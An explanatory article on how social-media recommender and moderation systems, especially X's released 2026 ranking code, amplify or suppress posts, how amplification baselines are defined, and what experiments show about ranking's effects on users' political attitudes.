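# Human Authority over AI Decisions to Promote or Suppress Content

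## How feeds and moderation systems choose what people see

Social networks, video sites and news apps hold far more material than anyone could look at, so they use software to pick what each person sees. A recommender system selects and orders content for each user, usually by predicting what the user will do with it. Content moderation applies a service's rules by removing, labelling, restricting or demoting posts (a demoted post stays on the service but ranks lower). Together, recommendation and moderation largely determine how many people a post reaches, and most of the time nobody at the company looks at the post. The largest services have too many users for staff to review more than a small share of posts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that 3.6 billion people used at least one of its apps each day.

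A chronological feed doesn't need prediction. It shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and the reader chooses which ones to read. However, most large services now open on a ranked feed.

Suppose a woman with 400 followers posts a photograph of a glass of brown tap water and writes that her taps have run like this for three days while the town council calls the water safe. What happens to her post depends on the service, and few services publish how their systems work. X, formerly Twitter, is an exception. It released the code behind its "For You" feed in stages during 2026. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) reports that on 13 August X added the working weights and the filters that can take a post out of recommendations.

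### The recommender pipeline

When somebody opens the app, the software loads what the company knows about that reader, chiefly the accounts she follows and what she has recently liked, answered or shared. It then gathers candidates, which are posts that might go into her feed. X (2026) describes two main sources of candidates in the notes to its code. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the reader follows. Phoenix searches everybody else's posts. It turns the reader's history into a list of numbers and each post into another list of the same length, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds up the products. The posts with the highest totals become candidates. So the woman's 400 followers can get the brown-water post through Thunder, but everyone else can get it only if Phoenix gives it a high enough total based on their own past behaviour.

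A first set of filters removes duplicates, old posts, posts the reader has already seen, posts from accounts she has blocked, and posts containing words she has muted.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, then uses the reader's history to estimate how likely she is to take each of several actions on a candidate post. X's notes from May 2026 list fifteen actions, from liking and replying to blocking the author and reporting the post. By August there were about sixty, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the newer code. With 2,000 candidates, that makes 120,000 estimates for one refresh of one feed. The network compares each candidate only with the reader's history, so a post gets the same score whatever else is in the batch. X can therefore store the scores and reuse them for three minutes.

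### From predictions to a score

Sixty probabilities do not make an order. To get one, the software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted chance that this reader takes the first action, and w₁ is the weight, or how much that action counts. Engagement-based ranking means ordering content by predictions of clicks, likes, replies, shares or viewing. An invented example with two actions shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Post A is a photo of a dog, and post B is about the brown water.

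| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, equal weights | Score, replies weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Post B | 4% | 4% | 0.08 | 0.24 |

The dog post ranks higher when likes and replies have equal weight, but the water post ranks higher when a reply counts as much as five likes, even though the posts and the reader are the same. The order changes once a reply counts for more than two likes (0.10 + 0.01w equals 0.04 + 0.04w when w is 2), and it changes in every feed with similar predictions. On a large service, one person can reorder millions of feeds by changing one weight.

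X's real weights also favour replies. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the August values as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link. With those weights, the dog post scores 0.10 and the brown-water post 0.22. But if the dog's owner and the reader follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight for an original post, which raises the dog post's score to 0.25 and puts it ahead again. A report has a weight of about −234. X multiplies that weight by the predicted chance that this reader will report the post, not by the number of reports already made, so the claim that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong. Even so, a predicted chance of one in a thousand would lower the brown-water post's score by 0.234, to just below zero.

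These values change. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reports that, in a file that came with Twitter's 2023 code, a reply was worth 27 retweets and a like was worth half a retweet. A reply was therefore worth 54 likes, compared with ten in August 2026. The two systems predict different things in different ways, so the ratios are not exactly comparable, but the company evidently had some choice in setting the values.

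Elon Musk, X's owner, said the algorithm had been "purely AI" driven since November 2025, as Social Media Today reported in January, and X writes that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature". Both statements are fair descriptions of the predictions, which the network learns from behaviour, but not of the weights, which are constants in a configuration file that anyone with access can edit.

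### Re-ordering under extra rules

The August code makes five adjustments after computing the sum, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists them in order.

The software puts posts whose negative predictions outweigh the positive ones in a narrow band at the bottom. To help newcomers, it can then lift one post to about fifteenth place in the feed, provided that the post has under 1,000 views and its author has under 1,000 followers. The brown-water post would qualify. The next rule lowers the scores of prolific authors' additional posts. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, and the third keeps 43.75%, with the part above a 25% floor halving each time. A fourth rule multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the reader does not follow by 0.75, which would cut the brown-water post's score from 0.22 to 0.165 for readers who do not follow its author. The last step balances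 score against variety, so that ten near-identical posts do not fill the screen.

These steps leave 50 posts, of which the reader gets 35. The other 15 are spares, because another system may still remove some posts. X may then reorder the posts so that advertisements appear next to content it considers safe for the advertiser.

These adjustments use arithmetic to apply the opinions that a feed should give newcomers a chance and should not let one voice dominate. They don't predict anything about the water or the dog. They count as amplification if they give a post more reach than it would have had under a stated baseline, so the answer depends on the choice of baseline.

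### The moderation pipeline

While the ranker estimates who will reply to the woman's post, the moderation system has to determine whether the post breaks a rule. Services differ in detail, but they usually start with checks that take few resources and run on everything, then use more intensive checks on a few things.

The signals that are easiest to collect come from user reports and from classifiers, which are models that estimate the probability that a post belongs to a category such as spam or graphic violence. X's notes describe a service named Grox that runs classifiers for spam, post categories and policy enforcement. Somebody has to set the threshold, which is the probability above which a post is flagged. Suppose 100 posts in 10,000 break a rule. A low threshold might catch 95 of them but also flag 300 innocent posts, so about three in four flagged posts would be innocent. A high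 threshold might catch 60 and flag 20 innocent posts. These figures are invented, but raising a threshold generally means flagging fewer innocent posts and missing more that break the rule. Setting the threshold is the same sort of decision as setting the weight of a reply in a feed's ranking, and it affects what people see just as widely.

X makes the trade-off differently for different readers. Its visibility rules either show a post, put it behind a warning that the reader can tap through, or drop it. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X skips 26 of the checks when the reader follows the author. Some of these checks rely on spam classifiers that engineers have tuned to catch as much as possible, which causes more false alarms. X accepts those false alarms when it recommends a stranger's post, but not when the reader has asked for the author's posts. So the brown-water post could disappear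 for the rest of the town but stay visible to the woman's 400 followers, and she might never notice. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the August release gave users a way to check their content for such restrictions.

In the next stage, a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, can judge a post against a written rule. A classifier trained on past health hoaxes might give the brown-water post a high score because it mentions water, safety and a lying council. An LLM can instead apply the rule's actual wording, such as a ban on false claims that endanger public health, and take into account that the woman describes her own tap and gives no medical advice, though it can also misread her post. An LLM costs more per post than a classifier, and services have tended to use it where the classifier's result is uncertain.

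Human reviewers come next, though Meta and TikTok have recently been replacing them with software. Reviewers typically get posts that are borderline, serious or widely seen, along with the relevant rule and the automated system's decision. The post's author can appeal, and a person or another model then reviews the decision. In April 2020, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, asked for automated moderation to be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. The title of York and McSherry (2026), *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, suggests that the group's writers have since given up on its being temporary.

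Appeals take time, and feeds replace posts quickly. Meta told investors that more than half of all recommended content on Instagram's main feed is less than a day old. If the system demotes the brown-water post on Monday and a reviewer clears it on Wednesday, the woman has won her appeal, but the post has already missed most of the readers it would have had.

### Language models and recommender agents

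In the pipeline described so far, the feed's aim is a list of numbers. X's reply weight is 5, the code specifies when it rises to 20, and the software applies both exactly as written. A recommender agent instead uses a language model that interprets instructions and takes several steps on its own to choose content. Someone might write "local news that matters to my family, nothing that just makes me angry", and the model searches, reads what it finds, judges each item against that sentence, perhaps searches again, and ranks the results.

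A person giving such an instruction can say what she wants without knowing what a weight is, but the instruction leaves a lot open to interpretation. The brown-water post is local, matters to families, and will make people angry. The weighted score ranks it by the predicted chance of a reply, while its rank under the written aim depends on how the model interprets the word "just", which an auditor can't check by looking up a constant in a file.

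The big services have gone less far in this direction than the phrase "AI-driven feed" suggests, though they moved quickly during 2026.

X's ranker is the one most closely related to a language model. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* noted in January that its architecture is ported from Grok-1, the language model that Musk's company xAI released openly. But the ranker predicts engagement rather than applying a written aim to what a post says, so it belongs with the earlier rankers.

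Meta uses LLMs alongside its ranking systems. In March 2026 its finance chief, Susan Li, told a conference that using LLMs for ranking was a bet on the future, which Digiday reported under the headline *'Not a big part of the work'*. By the end of July she was telling investors that an LLM automatically processes every public post in Instagram's Reels and main feed, for everything from topic to tone, and that the results can be used for ranking, recommendation and the enforcement of content policy. A single misreading of the brown-water post could therefore count against it in both ranking and moderation. Li had reason to make the work sound advanced to investors, but her statement about every public post is specific, and she said Meta was still developing recommenders built on LLMs from the start.

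Some platforms now also let users write down what they want to see. Instagram has a page named "Your Algo" where people type what they want more or less of, and Facebook has "Shape Your Feed". YouTube tested something similar in 2025 and announced it as a full feature, Custom Feeds, in September 2026. Keverenge (2026), in *YouTube is finally giving you more control over what shows up*, explained that viewers describe a feed in conversation and save it. A month after the announcement, the feature was open only to signed-in viewers in the United States, in English, with a limit of three feeds each or eight for paying members, according to Rijo (2026), in *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members*. A prompt expires after 30 days without use. Like a recommender agent, these features work from a written aim, but the companies have not announced that they use a model that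 takes several steps by itself. Most people still see the ordinary ranked feed.

### Where people already act

No person picks the 35 posts, yet people are all over this machinery. Human authority, in the sense of a person's effective power to make, change or stop a decision, can enter at five points:

- The objective, which is what the system predicts and what its owners count as success. Meta judged its largest Reels ranking update by visits to the app, reshares and time spent. It could have asked people whether they were glad they had watched.
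- The weights, such as X's 5 for a reply.
- The rules, including the discount for strangers' posts, the classifier thresholds and the written policies that an LLM or a reviewer applies.
- Exceptions to the rules. X's code has a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that takes certain posts out of recommendations, and a comment above it quotes the Brazilian statute. Somebody read a law and carved out a case.
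- Individual items, as when a reviewer hears the woman's appeal or an editor places a story on a front page.

Readers have a say as well, through whom they follow, what they mute and now what they type, but only over their own feeds.

Decisions made earlier on the list affect more posts, but the people making them know less about each one. Whoever set the reply weight moved the brown-water post up or down in thousands of feeds without knowing it existed, while the reviewer who reads it affects only that post. Software is also starting to play a part in these broader decisions. Meta says that LLM-powered agents now help its engineers evaluate content quality and test ranking changes. At present, people mostly govern the feed by setting rules and weights that software applies to posts they never see. The question is whether that is enough, or whether a service should leave some decisions to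 promote or hide a post to a human editor.

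## What counts as amplifying or suppressing a post

A service amplifies a post when it gives the post more reach than a stated baseline would have, and suppresses it when it gives the post less. People often use both words without stating the baseline. In *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) found that several American and European legislative proposals used "amplification" without defining it precisely.

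Suppose 20,000 people in the woman's town use the service, and the ranked feed shows her brown-water post to 240 of them, or 12 in every 1,000. A chronological feed would have shown it to the 160 followers who opened the app soon after she posted, or 8 in every 1,000. Compared with that feed, the ranked feed amplified the post by half. But without the discount for strangers' posts, the ranked feed would have shown it to 300 people, or 15 in every 1,000. Against this baseline, the service suppressed the post by a fifth. Both descriptions are accurate, so the woman can say the service suppressed her post while its press office says the service amplified it.

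### Four possible baselines

The invented figures below add two more baselines to the example.

| Baseline | Reach per 1,000 under the baseline | Effect of the actual feed (12 per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 8 | +50% |
| Random order | 4 | +200% |
| Same ranker without the discount for strangers' posts | 15 | −20% |
| What readers say they want | 12 | 0% |

Researchers usually choose the chronological feed as a baseline because it is simple and some services still offer one. It isn't neutral, though. Stray and colleagues point out that it gives more space to accounts that post more often and has no defence against spam. Somebody also has to decide what goes into it, such as whether a Facebook user should see posts from her groups or posts that her friends have commented on. On YouTube or Spotify, a chronological list of every new item would be useless.

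Random order removes the advantage of posting at the right hour, although an account that posts ten times still gets ten chances to be seen. If the software draws at random from everything on the service, every post has the same expected audience. For example, if a million people publish a million posts in total and each person views 100, the average post gets 100 views. Any post with more views than that then counts as amplified, so the comparison measures little more than popularity.

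A third baseline is the same ranker with one feature switched off. *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*, Eckles's (2021) testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, describes a similar test that Facebook ran before the 2012 US presidential election. The company randomly assigned over a million Americans to a ranker that boosted "hard news" from established outlets, and compared them with people on the usual ranker. Such a test can show what the boost did, but not how either ranker compares with a chronological feed, and outsiders can rarely run one. Still, this is probably the best of the four baselines for deciding who should control a particular rule, because it changes only that rule.

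The last baseline is what users say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, built a timeline on this basis for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets from each user's ranked timeline and the first ten from the chronological one, and asked the user whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Then they sorted the roughly twenty tweets by the answers and kept the top ten. Users rated tweets from the ranked timeline slightly higher than those from the chronological timeline, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower.

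By this baseline, Twitter was amplifying users' political opponents, because the ranked timeline contained more tweets from opponents than the users' own choices did. Someone who thinks citizens should hear from their opponents might want Twitter to do this. The pool of tweets was also small, and Twitter's ranker had picked about half of it, so the result may not hold for a feed that could draw on everything on the service.

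### The amplification ratio and Twitter's control group

Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, expressed the comparison with a chronological feed as a percentage:

amplification ratio = (share of users reached in the ranked feed ÷ share reached in the chronological feed − 1) × 100%

For the brown-water post, the ratio is 12 ÷ 8 − 1, or +50%. Replacing the 8 with 15 gives −20%. A ratio of zero means equal reach, and +100% means double the reach. Huszár and colleagues counted a user as reached if at least half of a tweet stayed on her screen for half a second. For a whole party's tweets, they counted each user once a day, however many of the tweets she saw.

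Twitter could measure both parts of the fraction because it kept a random 1% of its users on the old chronological feed when it introduced ranking in 2016. Huszár and colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter, compared this group with a random 4% of users who had the ranked feed. They studied tweets from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany, between 1 April and 15 August 2020.

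The ranked feed amplified all the major parties. In six of the seven countries, it amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left, and in Germany the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where the feed amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Britain, it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%. Parties of the far left and far right generally got less amplification than moderate parties in the same country.

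However, when Huszár and colleagues calculated a ratio for each politician separately, they found no significant association between party and amplification. The two results are compatible because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and each politician reaches 10 people in the chronological feed and 20 in an equally large group with the ranked feed. All four politicians have a ratio of +100%. In the first party, both politicians reach the same 10 people in the chronological feed but 40 different people between them in the ranked feed, so the party's ratio is +300%. In the second, they reach 20 different people between them in the chronological feed, and both reach the same 20 in the ranked feed, so the party's ratio is zero. Whether the ranker favoured the right therefore depends on whether one cares about a party's total audience or about equal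 treatment of individual politicians.

Algorithms also affected what the control group saw. Its members saw posts shared by people with ranked feeds, and Twitter still gave them personalised search results and suggestions of accounts to follow. Huszár and colleagues expected contact between the two groups to make the measured differences smaller than the true ones. The ratio also leaves out moderation, because Twitter applied removals and restrictions to both groups in the same way.

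Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023), called this the best measurement of amplification on a real service so far, but argued that a chronological baseline hides past favouritism. They simulated 100 accounts with identical interests. In each round, the software showed each account the posts closest to its own, but gave a few favoured accounts a bonus unrelated to relevance. Each viewer then had a 5% chance of following each account she was shown. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich compared how often the favoured accounts appeared in the ranked feed and in a chronological one. If the bonus had stayed the same throughout, they measured no amplification, however large the bonus was, because the favoured accounts had gained so many followers that they filled the chronological feed too. If the earlier rounds had been unbiased,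 a large bonus gave the favoured accounts about four times as many views as the chronological feed did.

Lum and Lazovich acknowledge that real people don't follow accounts at random, but any service that suggests accounts to follow can influence its own baseline. For content that nobody should see, they propose dropping the baseline and counting how many people saw it.

Readers' reactions can also make a short test misleading. Eckles imagines a reader who dislikes a relative's politics. The ranker shows her most of his posts about family and fishing and a few of his political ones. In a one-day test, a chronological feed would show her more of his political posts. After a month, she might unfollow him and see none of them.

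### The 2026 audit with AI agents

Researchers outside the company have no control group, so some create their own accounts. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o operate 1,120 accounts on X. They based 14 personas on US census data and the Pew Research Center's classification of political types, and gave each persona 80 accounts. From 5 to 28 November 2024, beginning on the day of the US presidential election, they scheduled eight sessions a day for each account, half on the ranked For You feed and half on the chronological Following feed. Each session lasted about ten minutes. GPT-4o read every post and, in the role of the persona, chose to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The researchers recorded over 200,000 post views.

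The ratio has the same form as the one in Huszár and colleagues' Twitter study, but it compares the share of each feed that a type of post takes up, not the share of users reached. In the table, an asterisk marks a result whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Ratio, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
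| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| By authors with many followers | 64.5% | +3.4%* | −11.0% | +38.4% |

Toxic posts have the highest overall ratio but start from a small share. They went from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%, while political posts went from 38% to about 43%, a bigger change in what the accounts saw. The increase in toxic posts was concentrated among left-leaning accounts. Right-leaning posts gained about equally among left- and right-leaning accounts, so it's hard to explain their gain as the ranker showing people opinions they already agreed with.

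Morosini and colleagues also changed the apparent age, gender or location of three-quarters of the accounts without changing the accounts' behaviour. On average this made little difference, and no average effect was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Further tests indicated that the effects varied between personas and partly cancelled out.

The ratios are hard to interpret mainly because For You includes posts from strangers and Following does not. The 39% increase in toxic posts could mean that the ranker favours toxic posts, or only that strangers' posts are more toxic than those from the accounts the agents followed. The researchers acknowledge that their ratio captures the whole change from switching feeds. That is what a reader needs to know to choose between the two tabs, but an engineer could not use it to decide which weight to change.

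The follow lists raise the problem Lum and Lazovich described. At the start, the language model chose whom to follow from X's page of suggested accounts. The resulting Following feeds held more than twice as much right-leaning as left-leaning content, and the ratios do not show how much of that came from X's suggestions. If the suggestions favoured the right, the true advantage is larger than 23%.

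Other audits have used different comparisons. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi's *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (2023) measured amplification only among accounts that volunteers already followed. For 51 far-left participants, Twitter amplified far-left accounts by about 22%, though with a wide margin of error (5% to 43%). Morosini and colleagues found no such boost for left-leaning posts among left-leaning accounts, but they measured a later feed and a wider pool. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) measured personalisation by comparing what left-leaning or right-leaning test accounts saw on X with what politically balanced accounts saw. If X promoted one politician equally to everyone, the ratio would be zero, even though a chronological baseline might show large amplification.

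The AI-agent audit is strong evidence that the two tabs showed its accounts different mixes of posts. It is weaker evidence about ordinary users, because all the accounts were new, the election dominated the news, and GPT-4o's choices of what to like shaped the feeds. X has since replaced its ranker, so the figures don't describe the feed of late 2026.

### What the author of a suppressed post can detect

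A service can reduce the reach of the brown-water post in several ways, and the woman would have very different chances of finding out.

If a service removes a post, views and replies stop altogether. The author can check whether it is still up by logging out or asking a friend to look for it. Leerssen (2023) argues in *An end to shadow banning?* that even if the service makes the post look to her as if it is still online, she won't be fooled for long unless hardly anybody read her posts before.

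The service can instead exclude the post from recommendations or search while leaving it on her profile and in her followers' feeds. Her followers keep replying, so nothing seems wrong. Researchers have built tools that check whether Twitter's search and search suggestions leave out a particular account. Recommendation feeds are harder to check because every reader gets a different one.

A demoted post can lose most of its readers. Daphne Keller's *Amplification and Its Discontents* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2021) cites a Facebook experiment in which demoting posts that fact-checkers had rated false reduced their views by 80% on average. Keller also uses "demote" for exclusion from recommendations, but the two differ in what a post's author can test. An author might notice an 80% drop but couldn't be sure of the cause. Her audience may have lost interest, rivals may have posted something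 better, or the company may have changed the ranker for everyone. A service that wanted to avoid detection could lower the post's rank gradually.

Finally, the service may take no action against the post but not promote it, because competing posts score higher. If 40 people see the brown-water post when the woman expected 240, she can't tell from the view count whether the service demoted it or readers weren't interested. If the service told her that no restriction applied, that would answer the question only if she trusted the service and knew what it counted as a restriction.

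"Shadow banning" is the common name for sanctions that the affected user cannot detect. Exclusion and demotion are shadow bans when the service doesn't disclose them. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) reports that in July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court awarded damages to Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist, because X had restricted his profile without telling him. European law now generally requires services to notify users of such restrictions. Leerssen notes that services use reduced visibility, which they often present as a milder alternative to removal, for borderline content, so the most debatable decisions are also the hardest for users to discover and contest.

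### Whether all ranking is suppression

If X shows a reader 35 posts and lifts one of them from fortieth place, another post drops out. If every reader views 35 posts whichever feed she gets, the total number of views is fixed, so the views that some posts gain relative to a baseline must equal the views that others lose. A ranker then can't amplify some posts without suppressing others. This would seem to mean that all ranking is suppression and that there is no reason to single out demotion.

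The arithmetic is right, apart from the assumption that readers view the same number of posts in every feed. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own experiments, in which people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed, so some posts could gain views without others losing as many. But the argument also implies that, with the ranked feed as the baseline, a chronological feed suppresses every good post that is a day old. The word "suppression" then no longer distinguishes sorting by date from burying posts by a critic of the town council. Stray and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about amplification, which on this reading just means showing something to people. They recommend saying how much more reach a post had in one named system than in another.

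Leerssen defines demotion as a later adjustment to the score a post gets from its predicted engagement. On X, the discount that lowers the brown-water post's score from 0.22 to 0.165 counts as a demotion, but ranking below a post that scores 0.30 does not. The company can apply this definition without comparing the feed to an imaginary one, because it can read the scores before and after the discount from its own software. A demotion in this sense is also something that a person or a rule did to the post, so the author can reasonably ask for an explanation.

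But a company can get much the same result without a later adjustment. X's penalty for posts that readers are likely to report is one of the weights in the original sum, so it lowers scores without counting as a demotion. X could also cut the reply weight until the dog post overtook the brown-water post, which wouldn't count as a demotion either. Leerssen accepts that his definition leaves out this broader power over ranking. A law that reserved only demotions for human editors would therefore let a company bury the same posts by changing a weight.

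## What ranking does to users and political attitudes

Ranking changes users' exposure, meaning the mix of posts they see. It may also change their behaviour, such as how long they stay and whom they follow, and their attitudes, such as which political problems they think are urgent. It may change public discourse too, if writers and politicians adapt to what gets seen. Researchers have to measure each of these effects separately, because a person can see twice as many posts attacking the town council without changing her views.

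The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly give some people a different feed. Many of them measure affective polarization, which is dislike of supporters of the opposing political party. Participants rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and researchers use either the rating of the other side or the gap between the two ratings. Researchers often report effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 54th percentile. A change that small wouldn't be noticeable in one person, but it could matter across millions of people.

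### Switching ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

Academics worked with Meta on a set of large experiments during the 2020 US election and published the main results in 2023. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed in place of the ranked one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these users saw a substantially different mix of political content and engaged less, but that the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. According to Milli and colleagues, the researchers measured polarization between two weeks and three months after the change. Other experiments in the set cut back reshared posts or ranked like-minded sources lower. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that these had no effect on political attitudes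 either.

Ranking had therefore changed exposure and behaviour without detectably changing attitudes. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, says the provisional conclusion was that algorithms had no measurable direct political impact. But the participants were already using ranked feeds when the experiments began, so removing ranking could not show how it had affected them earlier.

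### Switching ranking on at X

Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of switching X's ranked feed on and of switching it off, without help from X. In July 2023, they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. About 76% said they used the ranked For You feed, and 24% the chronological Following feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, so some switched ranking on, some switched it off, and the rest kept their usual feed. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

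The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. The figures are in percentage points, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals for switching on. Asterisks mark results that are not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9* |
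| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0* |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8* |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6* |

The Republican issues included inflation, immigration and crime. People who switched ranking on moved towards conservative positions on current questions, but neither switch significantly affected which party people identified with or how coldly they felt towards the other party (affective polarization).

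The researchers also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. Switching ranking off moved it 0.02 standard deviations, also in the conservative direction, and this estimate is precise enough to make a full reversal of the first effect very unlikely. This is stronger evidence of an asymmetry than a significant result for one switch and a non-significant result for the other would be.

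The estimates for switching ranking on are less precise. They rest on the 1,206 participants who started on the chronological feed, and the true effect on policy priorities could be anywhere from under one point to nearly nine. About 85% of participants said they had mostly kept to their assigned feed, and the estimates include those who hadn't. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. The experiment covered only X during one summer, and X has since replaced its ranking system.

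A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts rose from 32.0% to 33.0%. Huszár and colleagues had found a similar tilt to the right in most of the countries they studied in 2020, before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Posts from news organisations changed the most, falling from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the ranked one, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

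These figures do not show that anyone at X meant to promote conservatives. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the ranker promoted highly engaging political posts, which in this case happened to be more conservative. The average post in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, which fits his explanation. But seeing less than half as much news affects a reader in the same way whether or not anyone chose that result.

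### Why switching off may not undo the effect

The proposed explanation for the asymmetry is that people keep following accounts they discovered through the ranked feed. Suppose a reader in the brown-water town normally uses Following, tries For You for a month, and finds and follows a campaigner who posts about the council every day. When she goes back to Following, she still gets his posts.

Gauthier and colleagues collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among those who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of the people who switched ranking on followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. After seven weeks of ranking, participants' chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts, a rise of nine percentage points. Switching ranking off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people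 followed.

This could reconcile the findings from X with those from Facebook and Instagram. The Meta users who lost their ranked feeds kept the friends and pages they had added while using those feeds. Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether also fit this explanation, because leaving removes posts from followed accounts too. Deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Deactivation before the 2020 election lowered self-reported net votes for Trump, although that effect missed the threshold the researchers had set before seeing the data.

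Other explanations are still possible. People who deliberately choose a chronological feed may react differently to ranking. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on age, education and other characteristics, and the asymmetry remained, but they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control. They also did not test the effect of following on its own, which could be done by switching ranking on for some people while preventing them from following anyone new.

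The explanation is also needed for only some of the Facebook and Instagram results, those on opinions about policy and current events. Affective polarization didn't move in either direction on X, so its failure to change in the 2020 results may just mean that changing feeds rarely shifts feelings about parties within a few months. Nobody has reported a test on Facebook that switches ranking on for people without it, so applying the explanation there is still conjecture.

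If it is right, however, a company that reverses a bad ranking change won't necessarily reverse its effects, because users may keep following the accounts the change led them to. That makes it more important for somebody to examine a change before it reaches users.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between two feeds changes many things at once, but Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed just the position of hostile political posts. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's For You feed and sent it to a server, where a large language model checked the political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post with at least four counted as hostile.

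The researchers ran two experiments side by side, with 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. They moved hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment and added hostile posts from other participants' feeds in the other. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds kept their original order. The study lasted ten days, and the first three served as a baseline.

Participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more hostile posts ended up 2.48 degrees colder (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 4.79). These figures come from *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of a paper later published in *Science*. Northeastern University reports the final version's results as about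 two points in each direction, so the main finding did not change.

One experiment moved an average of about 85 posts a day down each user's feed, which cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%. The other inserted an average of 11 posts a day, which raised exposure by 23%. Adding a few hostile posts may therefore affect people's feelings as much as removing nearly all of them, though the intervals are too wide to be sure.

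Piccardi and colleagues compare their effects to about three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarization. This gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't mean that a week of better ranking undoes three years of polarization. The researchers surveyed participants the day after the experiment ended and don't know how long the change lasted. Participants also had to have some politics in their feeds already and agree to use X daily in a web browser. Even so, random assignment makes this good evidence that the position of hostile posts affects how people feel about the other party. An experiment that swaps a ranked feed for a chronological one might miss such an effect, because it changes the rest of the feed too.

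### Five alternative rankers over six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether similar changes would work for longer and on several services. Stray and colleagues held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. They used a browser extension to apply the five methods to people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The final sample was 9,386 American adults, 2,729 of whom kept the platforms' usual order.

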